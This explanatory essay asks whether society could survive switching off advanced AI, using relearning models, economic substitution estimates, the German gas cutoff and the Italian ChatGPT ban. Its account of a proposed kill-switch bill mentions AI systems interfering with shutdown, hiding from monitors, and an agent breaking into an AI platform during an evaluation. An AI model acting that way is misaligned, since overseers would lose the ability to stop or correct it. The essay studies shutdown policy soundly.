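# Whether switching off AI requires people to relearn skills or only to survive a temporary fall in output

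## The claim that dependence makes AI impossible to switch off, and the reply to it

A misaligned AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. It can do great harm without being conscious or hostile. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a badly specified objective or an unexpected generalisation can be enough.

The most direct remedy is a shutdown, in which people deliberately stop AI systems that are in use. Some writers argue that this remedy will eventually stop being workable. On this view, as a society gives more of its work to AI, fewer people can do that work themselves, until stopping the AI would hurt the society more than leaving it on. Others reply that people could stop the AI without being able to match it, if they could survive a sharp fall in production, as they did during the COVID-19 lockdowns, and rebuild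 from there. Much of this disagreement is less about AI itself than about how much electricity, water, food and medical care a population needs to stay alive, how long its stocks last, and how quickly people can relearn lost skills.

### The claim

The best-known statement of the claim comes from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the American bomber known as the Unabomber. *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* jointly printed the manifesto under duress, hoping to stop his attacks. Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made one passage famous in 2000 by reprinting it in full in *Why the future doesn't need us*. He had found it in a preprint by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and it troubled him more than anything else there.

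Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people. He expects people to let machines make more and more decisions, because the machines' decisions turn out better, rather than to hand over power in a single act or have machines seize it. Meanwhile society grows more complicated, until the decisions that keep it running are too hard for any human to make intelligently. At that stage the machines are in effective control, and people cannot just turn them off, because "turning them off would amount to suicide".

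Kaczynski argues that no human could run the existing system well, and concludes that people would die without it. His argument is incomplete because he does not consider a society that replaces that system with a smaller, cruder one.

A more recent essay, *Takeover Not Required*, reaches a similar conclusion by another route. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works to persuade humanity to stop before AI becomes too powerful to control, in a series whose writers speak only for themselves. The essay argues that organisations connect AI to their systems because it works. In 2016, for example, Google used AI from DeepMind to cut the energy for cooling its servers by 40%, and everybody soon plans around gains of that kind. Firms that stop to check their AI lose to firms that do not. *Takeover Not Required* describes two hypothetical investment firms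 with equally good trading systems. One employs a team to study every recommendation, while the other obeys at once, makes many more trades and earns much more money. The most capable system of the day therefore ends up running a good part of the economy without having seized anything, and any system able to threaten humanity would almost by definition be the most capable of its day.

Suppose a hospital adopts AI and goes from saving 100 lives a week to saving 200. Removing the AI would then mean losing 100 more lives a week instead of returning to normal, and the loss would grow with each stronger generation of AI. A shutdown also needs agreement among people who do not trust one another. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting all electric power for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected that this would waste production and endanger lives, and President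 Hoover settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. The essay also cites two accidental blackouts, which killed as many as 90 people in 2003 and some 700 in Texas in 2021, and predicts fierce opposition to anyone who proposes doing such harm on purpose. It therefore calls "We can just shut it down" a "fabricated option", which sounds available only because the speaker has left out the inconvenient parts.

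Kaczynski claims that people could not survive a shutdown, while the MIRI essay argues mainly that they would be unwilling to carry one out. Its author grants that people can shut down servers and take power grids offline, but doubts that they ever will. Evidence that a shutdown is survivable would refute Kaczynski's claim but leave much of the essay's argument unaffected.

The essay's hospital example also assumes that, without AI, the hospital would go back to saving 100 patients a week. That would require the doctors and nurses who used to save those patients to still be on staff and to have kept up their skills. If they have retired and their successors have never worked without AI, the hospital might save only 60, or 20. In that case the essay, if anything, understates the growing harm of switching off AI, because it counts only the loss of what AI added.

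Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, classes dependence as a way of losing control by accident. People might rely on AI for so long that they lose survival skills or control over infrastructure, or become unable to decide together to shut the AI off. Sienicki and Sienicki argue, however, that delegating work does not by itself amount to permanent loss of control, since people may keep the right to decide, substitutes for the system, and institutions that can reverse the arrangement. Whether people keep these varies from one service to another.

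### The reply

The usual reply starts from the lockdowns of 2020. Governments closed large parts of their economies, output fell steeply within weeks, and society did not come apart. If people could live through that, the argument goes, they could live through the loss of AI. Three terms help to state it exactly. An output collapse is a sudden, large fall in the goods and services a society produces. An essential function is a service whose interruption kills people within days or weeks, such as power, water, food supply or urgent medical care. Its minimum service is the share of normal output it must deliver to prevent widespread deaths. The reply then rests on four premises:

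1. People must restore a survivable minimum. They need not restore the output they had with AI.
2. Societies can bear a large, sudden fall in output.
3. People can keep essential functions above the minimum with the skills they have, or with skills they can regain in time.
4. The fall is temporary.

Premise 1 addresses the gap in Kaczynski's argument. Even if nobody can run the sophisticated system, a shutdown is not suicidal if a cruder one can keep people alive. The premise is hard to deny as a claim about what survival requires, but it leaves open what minimum a country of large cities would need.

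Premise 2 is about total output, and people usually cite the lockdowns to support it. But the total can be misleading, because the number of deaths depends on which output is lost. A country could lose a fifth of its output in tourism, restaurants and office work with few deaths, whereas losing the water supply would start killing people within days, even if it made up only one per cent of output.

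For that reason, premise 3 has to hold for each service separately. In an invented example, a town's waterworks normally delivers 100 units a day, and its minimum service is 40. When the automated controls stop working, the crew opens valves and starts pumps by hand and delivers 25 units on the first day. The waterworks' fallback capacity, the share of normal output people can deliver on day one without the automated system, is therefore 25%. The town is 15 units a day short of the minimum, and its tanks hold 60 units, enough to cover the shortfall for four days. Those four days are the buffer, the time that stocks, reserves and people's tolerance give before an interruption starts to kill people. The relearning time is how long the crew needs to regain enough skill to deliver the minimum. If it is three days, the tanks last long enough. If it is two weeks, the town goes ten days without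 enough water to live on, even though the crew eventually relearns the job.

A function therefore meets premise 3 if its fallback capacity already reaches the minimum service or if its relearning time is shorter than its buffer. In the first case, people only have to endure a worse supply for a while. In the second, they have to relearn the skills before the buffer runs out. "Relearn or merely survive" is a poor way to put the choice, because people survive by relearning where fallback capacity is too low. A single function that meets neither condition can defeat the reply, since food and electricity are of little use to a town without water. Whether and how a function meets the premise can also change over the years without anyone intending it, as experienced workers retire and managers run down stocks.

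Premise 4 covers a different danger, that a population might survive the shutdown at a third of its former income but remain at that level for decades because it lacks people who know how to rebuild what was lost. The comparison with a lockdown would then no longer fit.

If all four premises are true, a shutdown is survivable, but a government might still refuse to order one or give in to pressure to reverse it once shelves emptied. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to authorise an emergency shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable, and he lists food supply, pharmaceutical supply chains and spare capacity in power infrastructure among the priorities for preparation. On that view, strengthening premise 3 also weakens the case that a shutdown is a fabricated option. The hospital's managers would still face the loss of 100 patients a week, but they would know the size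 of that loss.

### How much gets switched off

"Switching AI off" can mean very different acts. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) note in *AI Kill Switches* that an operator can disconnect a single chip or an entire data centre, and that wider action may cause more collateral disruption. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) order the options from monitoring, through shutting down a model and then a data centre, to disconnection from the electrical grid, which comes last because it is the least precise and the costliest. To assess dependence at each scope, we need to know what would remain to do the work.

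| Scope of the shutdown | What stops | What can take over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model | Every service that runs on that model | An earlier model from the same developer, or a rival's |
| One developer's models | Every service built on that company's AI | Other developers' models, if they have computing capacity to spare |
| All advanced AI | The strongest models of every developer | Older or weaker AI, ordinary software, people |
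| All data centres | AI, and with it the online systems behind payments, records and deliveries | People with local machines, telephones and paper |

If a company has to switch off one model, it can often use a fallback model, an older or weaker AI system judged to be safer. Output falls by the difference in what the two models can produce, plus any losses during the changeover. Few people have to relearn skills, so the comparison with lockdown is too pessimistic. However, a control room built around one model may not work with another, and the fallback would be unusable if it had the same defect as the model it replaced.

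Both sides usually seem to be imagining a shutdown of all advanced AI. That shutdown is the real test of the four premises, because people do have to take work back, with the help of ordinary software.

Switching off the data centres would take away advanced AI and also much of the software people used before it. Society managed without advanced AI in 2019, but its offices, warehouses and ambulance services ran on software, and much of that software ran in data centres. A dispatcher who remembered the pre-AI job perfectly would still have to learn to work without that software, as people last did decades ago.

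The most severe class of response in Gruetzemacher's framework goes beyond data centres and shuts down power and production, accepting catastrophic collateral damage to prevent something worse. He warns that losing power infrastructure could affect life-support equipment for billions of people. A shutdown on that scale would kill people directly, even if they still had the skills to do their old jobs.

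Experts disagree about whether anyone could shut AI down at all. Colgan and colleagues conclude that US authorities could not lawfully cut a system's power fast enough. The reply, however, is based on the assumption that a working switch exists.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In 2026 American lawmakers considered the power to order an AI shutdown. In September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order that revived an idea from a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The order asks experts to consider a shutoff but does not yet require one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). In October Klaassen and Frazier objected in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that lawmakers had left it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be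 switched off and when that would be justified.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23. It is not law, and in late November it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. Its prospects are uncertain. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without consensus and a president still opposed to regulation.

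The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to keep the technical ability to stop the system running, cut off all or particular users, and shut it down altogether.

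A shutdown order would require the Secretary to determine, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents would include interference by the system with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage, and a loss of control in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Structured tests do not count. That exception matters because the sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, a breach that began in an internal evaluation.

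Once the Secretary had made this determination, the government could order the company to act in proportion to the nature and immediacy of the incident, up to a full shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and defying it could cost $20 million a day. In the table's terms, this is a power over one model or one developer's models. To stop all advanced AI, the Secretary would have to find an incident at every developer and issue each a separate order. The sponsors evidently had single models in mind, since they complained in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the Commerce Department had been forced to use an export law against two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

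Services that depend on a model would get little protection. When writing the rules, the Secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and a graduated set of measures, one of which is to move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. But the Secretary could consider both and require nothing. The emergency provision protects these services even less, because it ties the response to the gravity of the incident and does not mention the harm that the shutdown itself might do.

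A company under an order would have to preserve the model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work) and its operating data. It would also have to tell users, as far as practicable, about the order and how it might affect them. Within days of the bill's introduction, TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised the problem of how businesses that rely on these models would keep running. A retailer might lose some sales. A hospital or a water company would receive the same notice, with no guaranteed warning time, and the bill would not require it or the developer to have a fallback model or trained crew ready.

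## Losing output and losing the ability to produce

A hospital or water company that lost its AI overnight would have to decide how much service to aim for. The dispute over shutdown mixes up three possible targets: the level of service delivered with AI, the level people managed before AI, and the minimum level. In Kaczynski's argument, the target is the level delivered with AI, while people who say that society functioned perfectly well in 2019 have the pre-AI level in mind. According to the reply's first premise, only the minimum level matters for survival.

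### Butler's six weeks

In *Erewhon* (1872), a satire by the English novelist Samuel Butler, a treatise has persuaded a country to destroy its machinery. The treatise, which the novel reproduces, describes an extreme version of the problem in which every machine vanishes at once, down to the last knife, lever and rag of clothing. All machine-made food vanishes too, along with all knowledge of mechanics, so nobody can make new machines. According to the treatise, humanity would die out in six weeks, apart from a few miserable stragglers.

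Butler imagines people losing their tools, the knowledge to make more, and their stocks of food. If they kept the knowledge, they could start making knives on the first morning, and if they also kept the food, they would have some months to make what they needed. A shutdown of all advanced AI would remove far less, because the pumps, tractors, operating theatres, warehouses and libraries would still be there. The reply therefore assumes that people can lose the machines and keep the knowledge.

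That would have been a fair assumption for steam engines, since engineers and their manuals held the knowledge. It is less safe for AI, which takes over some of the judgement as well as the labour. *AI Debris* (2026) calls the human expertise lost in this way "capability debris". It argues that organisations that remove an AI system often expect the old abilities to come back by themselves, but may find that they lack skilled staff, that know-how nobody wrote down has gone, and that people no longer trust their own decisions. Where that has happened, switching off the AI takes away some knowledge as well as a machine. People would still be far better off than Butler's naked survivors, but closer to their position than the reply implies.

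The treatise's second argument is quoted less often and is harder to answer. The author argues in the concluding chapter, *The Machines*, that suddenly withdrawing steam power would not return people to the way they lived before steam, because steam had allowed the population to grow. Losing it would be as if the population had suddenly doubled with no extra means of feeding anyone.

This matters because the pre-AI level of output may no longer meet the minimum, though we tend to assume it safely does. That level was enough for the people and equipment of the time. Suppose a waterworks crew could always deliver 80 units a day by hand, in a town that needed at least 40. AI then raises output to 200 units, and the town triples in size, so it now needs at least 120. Even if the crew regained all its skills, some people would go without water. Advanced AI has existed for only a few years, which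 is too short a time for populations to triple, so Butler's mechanism is a weak threat for now. But managers could produce the same effect faster by closing the older plants, or by building homes and farms that only an AI-run network can supply.

### The cost of going back

MIRI's essay describes a hospital that saves 200 patients a week with AI and 100 without it. This example raises a different objection, which applies even if people can return to the old level of output. It is true that more patients would die if the hospital went back. But the pre-AI level seems neutral only because we have forgotten the deaths that came with it.

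However, the objection establishes only how much harm a shutdown would do, and whether that harm is justified depends on the danger of leaving the AI on. Suppose a city with this one hospital and a million inhabitants could carry out a shutdown, but a year without AI would lead to 5,200 deaths. If leaving the AI on carried a 1% chance of killing everyone in the city, the expected loss would be 10,000 lives and the shutdown would be the better choice. If the chance were 0.1%, the expected loss would be 1,000 lives and the shutdown would be a mistake.

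The essay doubts that it would, partly because the danger will stay ambiguous enough for reasonable-sounding experts to call one more step safe. Deaths at the hospital, by contrast, are easy to count. A shutdown also becomes harder to justify as AI improves. In the invented city, it breaks even at a 0.52% chance of disaster. If the next generation of AI saves 300 patients a week, the city would lose 200 a week by going back, and the chance of disaster would have to be twice as high to justify it. This is a good reason to expect a government to hesitate, but it doesn't affect whether the population would survive.

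The hospital example does show a weakness in the idea of a minimum service. Water has a fairly sharp minimum, because people can put up with dirty clothes but will die without a few litres a day. In a hospital, nearly every cut leads to somebody's death, so there is no comparable point below which deaths begin, and someone has to decide how many count as widespread. Premise 1 therefore holds for the survival of a population, but not of everyone in it.

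### A test

Whether people can reach the minimum in time depends on five quantities. The test below does not come from the literature, and its numbers are invented for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B | The buffer, or how long people can hold out | 5 days |
| m | The minimum service, as a share of normal output | 0.5 |
| h0 | The fallback capacity, or what people can deliver on the first day | 0.3 |
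| hmax | The ceiling, or the most people can ever deliver without the AI | 0.9 |
| T | The learning constant, which is larger when people learn more slowly | 30 days |

If people improve steadily with practice, their output after t days is

h(t) = hmax − (hmax − h0)e^(−t/T)

On this curve people close the same fraction of the remaining gap to their ceiling every day. With T at 30 days, they close about 3.3% of it each day and 63% of the original gap in 30 days. Psychologists and engineers have long used curves of this shape. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, derives the curve from a simple model in which a learner keeps meeting situations, masters each at the first encounter and never forgets it. If there are 30 equally common situations and one turns up each day, T is about 30 days. Adding forgetting to the model produces a ceiling where people forget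 as fast as they learn.

Setting h(t) equal to m gives the relearning time:

relearning time = T × ln[(hmax − h0) / (hmax − m)]

There are four possible results:

1. No relearning needed: h0 is already at or above m.
2. Relearning in time: people start below m but reach it before the buffer runs out.
3. Relearning too late: people would reach m, but only after the buffer has run out.
4. No human solution: hmax is below m, so no amount of practice is enough. (If the two are exactly equal, people get ever closer and never arrive.)

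The fourth result would show that Kaczynski was right about that function, unless a fallback model or ordinary software could make up the difference. We would need evidence about particular jobs to know whether there are already real systems that people could not operate themselves.

In the example, the relearning time is 30 × ln(0.6/0.4), or about 12 days. When the buffer runs out on day 5, people are delivering 39% of normal output but need 50%, which they don't reach until about a week later.

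Recovery time depends heavily on the target. Since the ceiling is 0.9, people will never match the AI. If they delivered 0.8 before AI, they need about 54 days to return to that level, but only 12 to reach the minimum. Showing that people could never replace the AI therefore doesn't settle whether they would survive without it.

A buffer of 13 days would close the gap by covering the whole relearning time. A fallback capacity of 0.45 would also close it, by cutting the relearning time to three and a half days, which fits inside the existing buffer. With rationing, people would be in time if they could live on 39% of normal output. Raising the ceiling hardly helps, because it has little influence on the first week. Even if people could eventually do everything the AI did, they would need ten days to reach the minimum. How much people can do on the first day therefore matters more for surviving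 a shutdown than how much they could eventually do.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on h0, which is easy to get wrong. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which proposes a framework for companies that rely on AI, says that human fallback counts only if it is staffed, the staff can still work without the AI, and they practise often enough. It calls the fallback "fictional" where a firm has scrapped the manual process or let it deteriorate. A plant could put 0.45 in its emergency plan and discover when the AI is switched off that the true figure is 0.3. In the example, it would then face a week's delay instead of having a day and a half to spare. Sienicki and Sienicki note that tested changeover procedures, independent fallback systems and retained expertise can lower the cost of stopping an AI system.

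The example is too pessimistic in treating the buffer as a fixed number of days. That suits a patient waiting for treatment, but a tank of water lasts longer as people improve, because the daily shortfall shrinks. Suppose the five-day buffer is a tank holding five times the first day's shortfall, and the town rations itself to the minimum from the start. The tank would last nearly eight days, and one about 14% larger would last through the whole relearning period. For some functions, a modest extra stock could therefore serve as well as a 13-day buffer.

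### Maximum tolerable period of disruption

Companies already plan for interruptions in a similar way. The usual method comes from ISO 22301, a business continuity standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its key term is the maximum tolerable period of disruption, which ISO's vocabulary *Security and resilience* (2025) defines as the time it would take for the harm from an interrupted product, service or activity to become unacceptable. Planners also set a minimum acceptable capacity and a recovery time objective. The glossary in the University of Oxford's *Business Continuity* defines this objective as the time, within the tolerable period, for resuming work at that capacity.

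In ISO's *Security and resilience* (2021), a guide to analysing the effects of disruption, the recovery time may not be longer than the tolerable period. The tolerable period corresponds to the buffer, and the minimum acceptable capacity to the minimum service, so this is the same condition as relearning before the buffer runs out.

But the guide focuses on harm to the organisation. Senior managers decide when an interruption becomes unacceptable, and the sample thresholds include a regulator suspending the company's licence, a drop in new orders and a leading news story. The list of possible harms includes health and safety, but the company chooses which ones to consider. A drug supplier with good insurance might decide it could tolerate a month's interruption, even if some patients would die within a week without its drugs.

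The recovery time is also an objective, whereas the relearning time in the test is a prediction. A manager can set a recovery time of two days before anyone has checked that the staff could meet it, although the guide does tell planners to specify the minimum knowledge and skills that staff will need. The test would be better if it adopted the guide's rule that planners should assume the disruption comes at the worst possible moment. A water company, for example, ought to measure its buffer at the end of a dry summer.

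*The Law of Stop* (2026) finds that no existing continuity rule requires the capacity to deliver a service without AI. The rules already aim at recovery objectives rather than at restoring normal service, which fits premise 1 well. The EU's AI Act says that developers "may" make a system robust through redundancy, which "may" include backup plans. *The Law of Stop* proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to sustain essential services while their AI is interrupted.

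### What the test leaves out

Real learning is less smooth than the formula. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, analysed 25,280 learning curves, each with 500 measurements, from four cognitive tasks. Several power laws joined together fitted the data better than a single one (on a power law, progress slows down more than on an exponential). People tended to get briefly worse at the joins and then do better than before, which suggests that they were switching to new strategies. A crew might therefore fall below the minimum again after reaching it.

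The shape of the learning curve also depends on the job. In Novikov's model, equally common situations give the exponential curve, and a long tail of rare ones gives a power law. His formula can be applied to two invented crews that start from nothing and meet one situation a day. The first crew faces 30 equally common situations, and can expect to handle 16% of what comes up after five days and 64% after thirty. The second spends half its days on a single routine and the rest on any of a hundred rare problems. It reaches 50% within five days but only 57% after thirty. If people can live on half of normal service, the second crew is much safer. If they need 60%, the second crew still falls short after thirty days despite its quick start, and the problems it has yet to meet may well include the most dangerous.

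The learning constant could also be far larger than 30 days. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a society that had delegated a skill to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover it. This result depends on the assumption that a fully lost skill can recover only through a very low rate of teaching.

The most serious omission is that the test looks at one function at a time, and essential functions depend on one another. Engineers often represent this with the inoperability input-output model, which *Fuzzy Consensus and Synchronization* (2011) sets out. Each infrastructure has an inoperability q, the share of its normal work that it cannot do. Slightly simplified, the model settles where

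q = Aq + c

Here c is the loss that each infrastructure suffers directly, and the matrix A records how strongly a failure in one affects another.

Suppose the shutdown directly cuts a town's power output by 40% and its water output by 20%. The waterworks needs power for its pumps, so each percentage point of lost power reduces water output by another half a point. The power supply needs some water for cooling, so each point of lost water reduces power output by a fifth of a point. With these knock-on effects included, the town loses 49% of its power and 44% of its water. If the minimum for water is 60% of normal output, the waterworks fails at 56%, although its direct loss alone would have left it at 80%. The model is linear, so it misses cases where a pump stops below a certain voltage. *Resilience of critical structures, infrastructures and communities* (2022) describes more elaborate economic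 models, called computable general equilibrium models, that can handle non-linear effects and let one input substitute for another.

Relearning can also be delayed when one service depends on another. Suppose power workers need 10 days to restore the minimum supply and have a 12-day buffer, while the waterworks crew needs 12 days and has a 13-day buffer. Considered separately, each would recover before its buffer runs out. But if the waterworks crew can't practise until there is electricity to run the pumps, the water comes back on day 22, nine days after the town has run out.

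## How far output would fall if AI were switched off

The reply's second premise is that societies can bear a large, sudden fall in output. Whether they can depends partly on how large the fall would be, which cannot be measured directly yet because nobody has shut down all advanced AI. Economic theory narrows the range of plausible falls somewhat, and a few cases in which people lost a single AI tool for days or weeks add a little more evidence.

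### Hulten's theorem

A small loss of AI would reduce output in proportion to what people spend on AI. In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved that, in an efficient economy, a small change in one producer's productivity changes total output by the same percentage multiplied by the producer's sales as a share of GDP. For example, if AI companies' sales were 5% of GDP and the companies became 1% less productive, output would fall by about 0.05%, regardless of who their customers are or what those customers make.

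The theorem works because firms keep buying an input until the last unit is worth roughly what it costs. The price therefore measures what the economy would lose without that last unit, but understates the loss from removing earlier units, which do more valuable work. A hospital that loses 1% of its electricity can dim the corridor lights, but if it loses 90%, it has to choose between the ventilators and the operating theatres.

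Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, estimated how inaccurate Hulten's theorem is for large shocks. They note that the retailer Walmart and US electricity production each have sales of roughly 4% of GDP, so the theorem implies that equal shocks to the two would do equal damage. This is hard to believe, since shoppers can go to another store. In their model of the US economy, a large shock to oil and gas does significantly more harm than one to retail trade, although retail is the bigger industry. They also recalculated the loss from the oil shocks of the 1970s, which is 0.23% of world output under Hulten's theorem and 0.61% after allowing for the difficulty of replacing oil.

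Even if AI accounts for a small share of spending, that is therefore weak evidence that switching it off would reduce output only slightly. Low spending may even accompany dependence, because when an input that is hard to replace gets cheaper, buyers spend less on it in total but need it as much as before. Rich countries, for example, spend little on tap water but still depend on it.

### A worked example

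To go beyond Hulten's rule, we need to know how easily other inputs can replace AI, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity between AI and labour is 0.5, a 10% rise in the price of AI relative to labour leads firms to use about 5% less AI for each hour of labour. At an elasticity of zero, inputs work only in fixed proportions. For example, a bicycle factory with half its usual wheels can make only half as many bicycles, even if it has all its usual frames.

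The simplest standard formula keeps the elasticity the same however scarce AI becomes:

Y = [s × a^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − s)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here Y is output as a share of normal, s is AI's share of spending before the shutdown, a is the share of AI that keeps running, and σ is the elasticity. All other inputs stay the same. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Y = a^s.

Suppose AI accounts for 5% of spending and a shutdown removes 90% of the AI in use. At an elasticity of 0.5, both exponents are −1, so the AI term grows from 0.05 to 0.5 and output is 1/(0.5 + 0.95), or 69% of normal. At an elasticity of 0.1, the first exponent is −9, so the AI term grows to 50 million, the other term becomes negligible, and output is 14% of normal. The table also gives the fall in output for smaller withdrawals.

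| Elasticity | Fall after losing 10% of AI | Fall after losing 50% | Fall after losing 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5% | 3% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 5% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 0.6% | 10% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 0.8% | 31% | 86% |
| 0 | 10% | 50% | 90% |

When people lose only a tenth of their AI, the elasticity hardly matters unless it is almost exactly zero, and Hulten's rule is close enough. When they lose nine tenths, the fall in output depends almost entirely on the elasticity and very little on AI's share of spending. At an elasticity of 0.1, output falls by 83% if AI takes 1% of spending and by 87% if it takes 10%. Anyone who argues that a shutdown would reduce output only a little because firms don't spend much on AI is assuming that AI is easy to replace.

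At any elasticity of 1 or less, the formula implies that withdrawing all the AI would reduce output to zero, which is false, since the world did without this technology in 2019. The error arises because the formula treats AI as a separate input, although people could do much of its work more slowly. Suppose that 10% of the AI keeps running and people take over another 40% of its work. The economy then loses half of its AI services, and at an elasticity of 0.1 output falls by 31% instead of 86%. The fall would be somewhat larger than 31% because these people would leave other jobs undone. The size of the fall therefore also depends on how much of AI's work people can take over, and the 86% figure applies to an economy in which they can take over almost none.

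For software, there is an estimate of which row of the table is realistic. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, as they adopted successive kinds of AI tool. With all of the tools, developers recorded 180% more commits (saved batches of changes) but published only 30% more releases, because people still had to review the code and decide what to ship. From this pattern, the paper estimates an elasticity of 0.25 between the AI's output and the human work that follows it.

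If AI were switched off and developers could still write code as well as before, they would lose the gains from AI, which means 64% fewer commits but only 23% fewer releases. Releases would fall less because the human bottleneck already limits how much AI adds to them. The table's figure for 0.25, a 73% fall in software output after losing 90% of AI, doesn't apply here. The 0.25 estimate describes how badly reviewing substitutes for writing code, whereas after a shutdown people could write the code themselves. All of this depends on developers having kept their old skills, and the estimate comes from the industry where AI has advanced furthest.

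### The German gas debate

Germans publicly debated a very similar question in 2022. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the government had to decide whether Germany could do without Russian gas, which made up about 55% of the gas it bought. *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022), published on 7 March, estimated that Germany could replace some of this gas with imports from other countries and burn coal instead of gas in power stations, leaving it about 30% short of its usual gas for a year. The paper forecast that this would lower GDP by between 0.5% and 3%. Its detailed model, a version of Baqaee and Farhi's, put the loss below 1%. A more cautious calculation, which assumed an elasticity of only 0.1, lower than earlier research had measured, put it at 2.2%.

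Industry leaders were appalled. Martin Brudermüller, chief executive of the chemical company BASF, asked whether Germans knowingly wanted to destroy their entire economy. The fear was that less gas would mean less glass, and so fewer bottles and less medicine for hospitals. Studies funded by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6% to 12%. Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that it was irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that didn't really work.

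Germany kept buying Russian gas, but Russia reduced the supply in steps from June 2022 and stopped deliveries through the main pipeline at the end of August. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, compared the forecasts with what followed. Germans used about 20% less gas between July 2022 and March 2023 than in earlier years; industry cut its use by 26% and households by 17%. GDP still grew by nearly 2% in 2022, though it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. Some energy-intensive industries, such as chemicals and glass, cut production by up to 20%, but these cuts did not cascade through the economy, and industrial production as a whole declined only slightly.

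Moll and Schularick were reviewing a forecast they had helped to write, so readers may want to discount their verdict a little. They concede that actual growth is not a direct test of a forecast about what would have happened otherwise. But it is a good enough test of the gloomiest predictions. If the cutoff had reduced GDP by 12%, the German economy must have been on course to grow by about 12% in a year without it.

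The formula used in the AI example also shows why the pessimists overestimated the loss by so much. Gas made up about 1% of German spending. If nothing could replace it, a 20% cut would lower output by 20%. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.05, the loss is 2.7%. Moll and colleagues suggest that executives who saw no way to replace gas were often right about their own plants but wrong about the country as a whole. If a chemical company could not make ammonia without gas, its customers could import ammonia. Plants can also change if they have some months to prepare, and at least one glassmaker switched its furnaces from gas to fuel oil.

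This is good evidence against the idea that an economy must collapse when it loses an input its engineers consider indispensable. It is a seriously limited guide to an AI shutdown, because Germans cut their gas use by a fifth, whereas the worked example removes nine tenths of AI. With an elasticity of 0.05, the formula gives a loss of 2.7% for the German cut but 87% for a cut of 90%, which the German economy did not come close to facing.

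Germany also had advantages that might be missing after an AI shutdown. It bought gas from other countries, but a worldwide shutdown of advanced AI would leave no foreign supplier. It had gas in storage, and its stores were still about 65% full at the end of the winter, but AI services can't be stored for later use. It also had months to adapt. Importing goods such as ammonia helped protect German GDP, but this kind of substitution may do little for an essential function such as a town's waterworks, which can't be imported.

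Much of Germany's adjustment was also a response to prices. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, agreed that the forecasters had been right but stressed that their prediction assumed working price signals and incentives, and that there are plenty of examples of bad policy. After an AI shutdown, selling the remaining 10% of AI to the highest bidders would reduce the fall in total output, but an investment bank might outbid a water company. A government that wanted to keep people alive might have to give the water company priority and accept a larger fall in output.

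### When people lost their AI

Researchers have measured what happened to the work of several groups of people who suddenly lost an AI tool. In the most studied case, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from 1 April 2023 until late that month.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared Italian programmers on GitHub with those in Austria and France. It reported that Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT. The paper measured output as the chance that a programmer published a release on a given day, which fell by 1.2 percentage points, against an average of 2.4%. Total activity did not change measurably, and the effect on releases had gone by the end of the week.

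A year later the same economists withdrew their headline finding. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which used data on more than 36,000 users and better measures of output, found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced programmers, though they did a little less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT. In the first two business days without it, they were about 10% more likely to produce anything, and the quality of their work improved. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest this was because ChatGPT often gave wrong answers to programming questions, which beginners took a long time to notice and fix.

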